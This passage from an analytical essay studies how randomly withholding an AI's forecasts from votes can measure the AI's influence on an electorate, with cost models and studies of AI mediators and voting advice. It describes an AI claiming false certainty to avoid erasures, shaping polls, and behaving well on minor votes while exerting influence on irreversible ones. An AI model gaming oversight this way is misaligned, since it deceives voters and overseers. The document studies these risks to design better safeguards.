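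An early effect may also be a poor predictor of the effect on the vote. If influence on a referendum faded as fast as it did in the British persuasion trials, a 5-point effect in the next day's poll would shrink to about 0.7 points by a polling day 5 to 10 months later. A proxy can even rank two systems in the wrong order, as opinion surveys would have done in the petition experiments.

Analysts could correct a proxy if they knew how early effects translate into final ones, but they would have to learn this from votes where they had measured both, and each vote would supply one observation. Google had the same difficulty with its long-term studies of ads. A proxy is most useful as a warning, because a large effect in next-day polls gives the operator a reason to investigate before the vote.

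### Withholding more often where it matters most

The operator doesn't have to use the same withholding rate for every vote. Erasures reveal most where the AI's predictions are least reliable, so the operator can withhold its output more often in those votes. Analysts then have to give each withheld error a weight of one divided by its withholding rate. The estimate is the average over all N votes of

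f + (I/ε) × (Y − f)

where I is 1 if the operator withheld the output and 0 otherwise, and ε is now the rate for that particular vote. A vote with a 5% rate counts 20 times when it is withheld, to make up for the 19 times out of 20 when it would not have been.

Suppose the AI typically misses by 6 points in 20 difficult votes and by 2 points in 80 routine ones. If the errors average out to zero, erasing its output at a uniform rate of 10% gives a standard error of 0.97 points. The best rates are proportional to the typical errors, about 21% for difficult votes and 7% for routine ones. These rates lower the standard error to 0.82 points with the same expected number of erasures, ten. A uniform rate would need about three more erasures to match that.

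Without weights, the estimate would be biased, because the difficult votes are overrepresented among the withheld results. If the yes share averaged 50% in the difficult votes and 70% in the routine ones, the true average would be 66%, but the unweighted average of the withheld results would be about 61%.

Letting the AI decide which votes are difficult removes its incentive to be honest. An ordinary counterfactual oracle cannot change the withholding rate, so the rate doesn't affect which answer is best. If the rate depends on how certain the AI claims to be, the AI can raise its expected reward by claiming certainty to avoid erasures. Suppose the tram result would vary by 6 points around 48%. An honest AI predicts 48% and admits its uncertainty, so the operator sets a rate of 20%. Its expected reward is −0.2 × 36 = −7.2. If it instead predicts 53% and claims to be sure, the rate falls to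 5% and the expected reward rises to −0.05 × (36 + 25) = −3.05.

Dividing each score by the withholding rate would remove this advantage, giving the honest answer an expected reward of −36 and the false one −61. But the estimate could still be badly wrong. Suppose an AI claims certainty about 20 of 100 votes, the operator lowers the withholding rate for those votes to 1%, and the AI's predictions for them are 10 points too high. The error raises the average prediction across all 100 votes by 2 points. There is an 82% chance that the operator withholds none of the 20 and the error goes uncorrected. If the operator withholds one, its weight of 100 lowers the estimate by 10 points instead of 2. The correction averages 2 points over many random draws but never equals 2 points in any one draw.

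The operator should therefore set the rates before the AI gives its answer, using a published rule with a minimum rate for every vote. The rule can be based on the legal type of the vote, the results of earlier votes on the subject or disagreement among pollsters. Polls are safe to use only if the AI has not already shaped them. An AI that has advised voters for years could make opinion look settled on the subjects where a check would expose its influence.

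## What does withholding cost, and how often is it worth doing?

To set a withholding rate, the operator also needs to know how much help each erasure takes from the people who decide without the AI. What the erasure reveals benefits people who face later decisions.

### A cost model

Suppose an electorate expects to make N decisions, and the operator withholds the AI's output from the first K. The electorate loses c, the value of the AI's help, on each of those K decisions. (In the discussion of leakage, c was the share of people who switch to another AI.) The K results give an estimate of what people decide without the AI, which voters use to judge how far to trust the AI in the remaining N − K decisions.

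Errors in the estimate make those later decisions worse. The model assumes that the damage grows with the square of the error, so an estimate that is 4 points off does four times as much damage as one that is 2 points off. Each later decision loses v times the squared error, where v converts squared points into the same unit as c. The squared error averages σ²/K, so the total loss is

cK + v × (N − K) × σ²/K = cK + vσ² × (N/K − 1)

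The first term grows as the operator withholds more, and the second shrinks. The total is smallest when one more erasure costs exactly as much as it saves, which happens at

K = σ × √(vN/c)

The best number of outputs to withhold, K, therefore grows with the square root of the number of decisions, N, so the best rate, K/N, falls as N grows. An electorate that makes 100 times as many decisions should withhold ten times as many outputs, at a tenth of the rate.

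The best withholding rate also depends on the ratio vσ²/c, where vσ² is the damage to one later decision when the estimate comes from a single erasure, and c is the loss from withholding AI output from one decision. The table gives the best rate for three values of this ratio.

| Decisions (N) | Ratio of ¼ | Ratio of 1 | Ratio of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16% | 32% | 63% |
| 100 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
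| 1,000 | 1.6% | 3.2% | 6.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 1% | 2% |

At a ratio of 1, the formula gives about three erasures for ten decisions and 100 for 10,000. A 1% rate is therefore right for 10,000 decisions but far too low for ten, where it would probably produce no erasures. The ratio also differs between settings. A platform with ten million users and a 1% holdout withholds the feature from 100,000 people, which matches the formula only if the ratio is about 1,000. That ratio could be reasonable, because one user's behavior is very noisy and a user who misses a feature loses little.

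The operator needs only rough values for v and c. When N is large, withholding twice or half the best number of outputs raises the total loss by only about 25%, and the operator would have to misjudge the ratio of v to c by a factor of four to be that far off. The best number, K, is proportional to the unexplained spread, σ, so if analysts predict each vote well enough to halve σ, the operator should withhold half as many outputs.

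### Where the model breaks down

The formula gives 3.2 erasures for ten decisions, but K has to be a whole number. With c as the unit and a ratio of 1, the total loss is 5.3 for three erasures, 5.5 for four, 6 for two and 10 for one, so rounding to three hardly matters. Leaving the number of erasures to chance matters more. If the operator erases each vote independently with a probability of 32%, the expected loss is about 6.2, even leaving out the 2% of cases with no erasure.

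The model also places every erasure at the start. An erasure in the first of ten votes can improve nine later decisions, while one in the ninth can improve only one. An operator who uses separate coins could therefore start with a high rate and lower it over time, keeping it above zero.

A more serious omission is that people usually know something before the first erasure. Suppose opinion polls and votes from before the AI existed already give an estimate that typically misses by 3 points. If σ is 6 points, that is as good as four erasures. At a ratio of 1, the best number of new erasures becomes

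√(N + 4) − 4

For 100 votes this is about six. For ten votes it is below zero, so the information from an erasure isn't worth losing the output. *Value of information methods to design a clinical trial* finds a similar threshold in medicine. In its main example, doctors already expect a new treatment to be worthwhile, and the best trial size is zero if fewer than about 3,000 people could benefit. Above that threshold, the best size grows roughly with the square root of the population. However, a counterfactual oracle needs an erasure rate above zero, because without erasures it has no incentive to be honest.

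The value of the estimate may also not grow with N. Suppose a country needs the estimate only once, to decide whether to license the AI, and the loss from an error is w times the error squared. The total expected loss is then cK + wσ²/K, and the best K is σ × √(w/c), which doesn't depend on N. If that comes to ten erasures, the operator withholds 10% of 100 decisions or 0.1% of 10,000.

Finally, the model adds up losses as if they were interchangeable, which fails when one decision is irreversible. If one of the ten votes is about a flood barrier, and the loss from going without help there is 50 times the loss in an ordinary vote, a 32% chance of withholding adds about 16 to an expected loss that would otherwise be about 6, which is a reason to exempt that vote. But the AI might also steer the town into something it cannot undo, such as selling its only reservoir, and a record that gets more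 accurate over the next nine votes would come too late to prevent that.

### Square-root rules in medicine and marketing

Medical statisticians found the same square-root relationship when they asked how large a trial of a treatment for a rare disease should be. In *Determination of the optimal sample size for a clinical trial*, Stallard, Miller and colleagues (2016) count the benefit to everyone who will need treatment, during the trial or after it. They prove that when the population is large, the best trial size grows with the square root of the population size. This holds for a wide range of outcomes and ways of valuing them.

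In one of their examples, 100 people need treatment. The standard treatment works half the time, and every success rate for the new one is equally likely. The best plan is to give nine people the new treatment, then give the other 91 whichever treatment looks better. The approximate formula gives ten, which is √100, and would give 100 for a population of 10,000. The cost model gives the same numbers with a ratio of 1.

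Such small trials make many mistakes by conventional standards. In another example, after a trial of about 100 patients, a treatment that only breaks even would be recommended 39% of the time, although a very good one would almost never be missed. A conventional trial with 90% power to detect a modest improvement would need 704 patients, which would be best only for a population of a little over 100,000.

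This changes how to read the waits of decades and centuries calculated earlier, most of which came from requiring 80% power and a 5% false alarm rate. An electorate with ten votes cannot meet that standard, and by this reasoning it shouldn't try. It should use its best estimate and accept that it will often be wrong. Errors are easier to accept when the electorate is discounting the AI's next forecast than when it is publicly accusing a developer of manipulation.

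When the future population is unknown, Stallard and colleagues replace N with the number of patients expected before a better treatment arrives. For an electorate, the equivalent is the number of votes expected before the developer replaces the AI. With three referendums a year and a new model every year, N is 3. At a ratio of 1, the formula gives 1.7 votes in which to withhold the AI's output, so more than half of the votes would be used to learn about a system that will soon be replaced.

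Marketing has its own version. Feit and Berman (2018), in *Test & Roll*, consider a company that tries two versions of something on some customers and then gives the better one to everybody else. If r is the spread of individual results divided by the spread the company expects between the versions' true averages, the best number of customers to test on each version is

√[N × r²/4 + (3r²/4)²] − 3r²/4

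For a website with 100,000 visitors, this gives a test size of 2,284 visitors per version, while a conventional test would need 18,468. The smaller test picks the worse page 10% of the time instead of 3.6%, but it produces 476 more clicks on average because far fewer visitors see the worse page during the test.

When N is small and results are very noisy, the test size given by the formula approaches N/6 per version. An electorate with ten votes would hold one or two with the AI and one or two without it, then use whichever worked better for the rest. The company can tell which version worked better because it can count clicks. An electorate can't tell from vote counts whether a town was right to build a tram line, so it can learn how the AI changes its decisions much more easily than whether the AI improves them.

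The two test groups need not be the same size. Feit and Berman used 30 past tests by a retailer that mailed catalogs to some customers and not to others. Because the retailer expected catalogs to raise sales, the best plan for 100,000 customers was to mail catalogs to 1,884, withhold them from 588, and then decide about the rest. Prior confidence in a product can therefore justify a small holdout. If the product is an AI that might manipulate voters, the operator would need grounds for that confidence that don't come from the developer.

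### When the two conditions cost different amounts

A simpler rule applies when the operator has a fixed budget and pays for every observation. If a withheld unit costs c₁ and a supplied unit costs c₀, and results vary equally in both groups, the most precise comparison has

(number withheld) / (number supplied) = √(c₀/c₁)

If withholding costs four times as much, the withheld group should be half the size of the other.

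In their study of the 2020 US election, Allcott and colleagues paid participants $150 to stay off Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, or $25 to stay off for one. They put fewer people in the expensive group to get more statistical power per dollar. The rule gives a ratio of √(25/150), or 0.41, which would put 29% of participants in the six-week group. The researchers put 27% there. An even split would have cost about 18% more for the same precision.

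The agreement is less close if we include other costs. Everyone could also earn $45 for completing surveys, and including that raises the costs to $195 and $70 and the best share to 37%.

The rule is of little use for referendums, because the country holds them anyway and the limit is their number rather than a budget. It is more useful for panels. If a panel costs $100,000 to run and going without the AI loses another $20,000 worth of help, the best share of panels to withhold from is 48%. An even split is nearly ideal when running the panel is the main expense.

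### What do groups lose without AI help?

The value of c depends on what people use when the AI is absent. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Members of a small group, usually five people, privately write their opinions on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. The AI drafts statements that all of them might endorse, the members rank and criticize the drafts, and the AI revises them.

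With a mediator, agreement grew by about 8 percentage points on average, measured as the gap between the share of a group on one side of a question and the share on the other. In one set of groups, the share that were unanimous rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Agreement did not change when people only read and rated one another's opinions without a mediator.

The AI's benefit was much smaller when compared with a human mediator. In 75 groups, one member competed with the AI to write statements and earned a large bonus for each one the group preferred. Participants preferred the AI's statement 56% of the time. These mediators had some training but were not professionals, and opinions converged to a similar degree in the rounds they won. Tessler and colleagues see the AI's main advantage in speed, fairness and scale, since it needs seconds where a person needs minutes. *Can AI mediation improve democratic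 deliberation?* (2026) cites a study on Stanford's online platform in which participants rated AI-moderated discussions as highly as human-moderated ones on several measures. If a good human moderator is available, withholding the AI may cost little more than that person's fee.

It is also unclear whether more agreement is a benefit. In a virtual assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, support for making asylum easier to obtain rose from 39% to 51% after sessions with the AI mediator. This rise could be the result of deliberation, but some of it could also have come from manipulation by the AI. The researchers found no sign that slanted statements caused the shifts. But every group in the assembly used the mediator, so nobody knows how far opinions would have moved without it.

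An AI can also help without drafting anything. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 391 groups of three to one of three preparations for an online policy discussion. In the first, each member spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked about their reasoning and took no side. In the second, members answered similar questions alone in writing, and in the third they watched an irrelevant video. The chatbot raised a score for discussion quality by 0.31 standard deviations compared with the video and by 0.27 compared with writing alone. A typical group with the chatbot would rank above about 62% of the groups that watched the video. A language model assigned the score based on things like justified arguments and respect for opponents, so it does not measure whether a group reached a better decision.

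A field study in Kirklees, in northern England, comes closer to that. For *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (2026), Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby held two half-day meetings of residents on local climate policy, one with an AI assistant that drew on local documents and one without. Two council officers and a researcher scored the proposals without knowing which meeting had produced them. Proposals from the meeting with the AI scored about 37% higher on average.

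The meeting with the AI also produced fewer proposals, 18 instead of 24, because consulting the AI slowed the discussion. Multiplying the number of proposals by one officer's average score gives a total of 121 with the AI and 123 without it. Both meetings produced some high-scoring proposals, but the one without the AI also produced some very poor ones. A council that planned to adopt only the best few might therefore lose little without the AI.

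The evidence is also thin. Spaiser and colleagues report statistically significant differences, but their tests treat the 42 proposals as independent even though they came from only two meetings. The meetings had 14 and 15 participants, and all three men were in the meeting without the AI. As with a single withheld region, any other difference between the two groups could explain the result. The facilitators also worried that the assistant made people trust their own experience less.

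### Help that is also influence

AI help for voters is mostly information and advice. Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas. Those who used an AI voter guide reported a stronger intention to vote and a closer match between their policy views and their chosen candidates than those who used their preferred source. Macdonald (2026) reports large gains in knowledge from a voting-advice chatbot in three experiments with nearly 2,900 politically unaffiliated voters under 35.

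Helping voters choose a party is hard to separate from influencing them. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, gave Google's Gemini 3 Flash the views of 6,022 German voters on taxes, immigration and climate, and asked which party each should have supported in 2025. They compared its advice with the actual votes, using experts' ratings of the parties' positions. If the voters had followed the advice, just over half would have chosen a party closer to their views on these issues than the one they voted for, and about 12% would have chosen one further away. The predicted gain was 43% larger for the least politically interested voters than for the most interested.

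But Gemini recommended the far-right AfD to 29% of the sample, while a simple formula based on the experts' ratings recommended it to about 19%. Gemini recommended the left-wing Die Linke to under 2%, against 5% for the formula. If everyone had followed Gemini's advice, most voters would have been better matched, but about a tenth of the electorate would have moved toward the AfD for reasons Atkinson and Saproza could not trace. An operator who counts only the better match will overstate c.

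None of these studies gives c in a unit that an operator can compare with the value of a better estimate. But the price of a substitute sets an upper limit on c. If a human facilitator can do the AI's job for $5,000 and the operator hires one, withholding the AI from an assembly costs at most $5,000.

### The price of an assembly

Convening extra panels or assemblies only to get more observations costs far more than a facilitator. Mc Donagh reports in *Citizens' assemblies cost taxpayers over €6.8 million, new figures reveal* that Ireland has spent more than €6.8 million on five citizens' assemblies since 2016, or about €1.4 million each. New America's *Dollars for Democracy* puts the cost of an assembly in Petaluma, California, at $450,000. Another in Fort Collins, Colorado, had a city budget of $150,000, but donations and volunteered staff time brought its full value to nearly $500,000.

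Small assemblies can be much cheaper. DemocracyNext's *Before the assembly* gives costs from $47,500 for a local assembly in Brazil to several million euros for a national one in France. Much of the money goes to members and facilitators, so leaving out the AI saves little.

Twenty panels on one question, the largest number considered earlier, would cost $9 million at Petaluma's price and just under $1 million at the Brazilian price. Halving the standard error would take 80 panels and cost four times as much. Withholding a forecast from voters in a referendum that will happen anyway needs no such budget, but those voters lose any help the forecast would have given them.

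### People who refuse to go without AI

People may also refuse to take part. METR (2026), a research organization that evaluates AI systems, had this problem when it tried to measure how much AI speeds up programmers. In its first trial, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. A second trial began that August with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each.

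By then, many developers did not want to work without AI. Some declined to join the study, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made refusals more common.

The missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so the trial probably underestimated AI's benefit. Returning developers were an estimated 18% faster with AI and new developers 4% faster, but both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tried to adjust for the missing tasks and developers, and estimated a speedup of about 20% using assumptions chosen to favor a large speedup.

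Reluctance is a poor measure of c, because METR found in its first trial that developers' own estimates of their speedup could be quite unreliable. It still matters to an operator, since officials who dread a vote without the AI might postpone it or leave it out of the scheme. One redesign METR is considering would give developers fixed tasks. Similarly, the operator could fix the list of votes before the first draw, so that nobody can remove a vote after imagining it without the AI.

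### Is it fair to withhold help?

Random withholding leaves some people with less help than others. If the operator withholds the output from five of 50 regions, voters there help decide a national question with less information than voters elsewhere. Withholding it from the whole country treats regions equally, but people who can pay for other advice lose less than those who can't. If the German results hold more widely, the least interested voters would lose the most.

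Consent is harder to obtain than in an ordinary experiment. Allcott and colleagues got informed consent from every participant and approval from an ethics board, and anyone could log back in at any time by giving up the payment. Voters couldn't withdraw in the same way because they can't leave the electorate. The electorate could approve the scheme by referendum, but this would bind the people who voted against it. The AI would also have to stay out of the referendum campaign.

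The result of a collective decision is also binding. A town that rejects a flood barrier decides for its children and for people who never voted, whereas a patient who receives the worse treatment in a trial can often switch later.

Defenders can reply that nobody knows whether the help is worth having. CyberScoop reports that two chatbots made no errors about voting in tests across three US states in 2026, but that ChatGPT gave incomplete lists of candidates for governor 88.9% of the time. UChicago News' *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?* describes a chatbot for ballot measures whose developers are still testing whether it helps voters more than other sources do. If the help is harmful, c is negative and the people without it are better off. As evidence of a benefit accumulates, this reply weakens and the operator should lower the rate.

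The operator can also limit the loss by providing a substitute. In the California experiment that Ash, Galletta and Opocher report in *BallotBot*, participants who did not get the chatbot got the digital version of the official voter guide.

Another defense is that a lottery is fair because everyone faces the same risk. Citizens' assemblies rely on this idea when they choose members by lot. But equal chances can produce unequal results when there are few draws. If each region has a 10% chance of going without the AI in each of ten votes, about 35% of regions will never go without it and about 7% will go without it three or more times. The operator could even this out by having regions take turns, but then people could predict which region would go without the AI next.

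*Biostatistics for Evidence‐Based Medicine* warns that a medical trial that is too small may miss a real effect, while one that is too large may expose more people than necessary. Almost any withholding scheme for an electorate is too small by conventional standards. The square-root results show that a test too small to reach significance can still improve later decisions, but only if people will act on weak evidence. If officials plan to ignore anything short of significance, they have no good reason to burden people by withholding help for the sake of information.

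#### Starting with low-stakes decisions

The most practical compromise is to withhold the output only from decisions that matter little or are easy to reverse, such as the opening hours of a library. This lowers c and gives people practice, but the estimate then describes only those decisions.

Suppose the AI adds 1 percentage point to the yes share in each of 80 routine votes and 6 points in each of 20 important ones, so its average effect is 2 points. An operator who withholds only from routine votes will get an estimate of about 1 point, and more routine votes will make that estimate more precise without bringing it closer to 2. The bias could also go the other way, because people may hold weaker opinions about minor questions and be easier to sway. The operator can't tell from the routine votes alone which way the estimate is biased.

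Exempting important votes sets their withholding rate to zero, which also removes the incentive for honesty on the votes where it matters most. An AI with aims of its own could behave well in votes on library hours and use its influence only in the vote on the reservoir.

The operator can withhold AI output less often from important votes instead of exempting them. The best rate for each vote is proportional to its typical prediction error divided by the square root of the value of the help lost. If the errors are the same size and help is worth 25 times as much in important votes, their best rate is a fifth of the rate for routine votes, for example 2% instead of 10%. Analysts can then weight the results to remove the bias on average. With 20 important votes at a 2% rate, though, there is a 67% chance that the operator doesn't withhold output from any of them.
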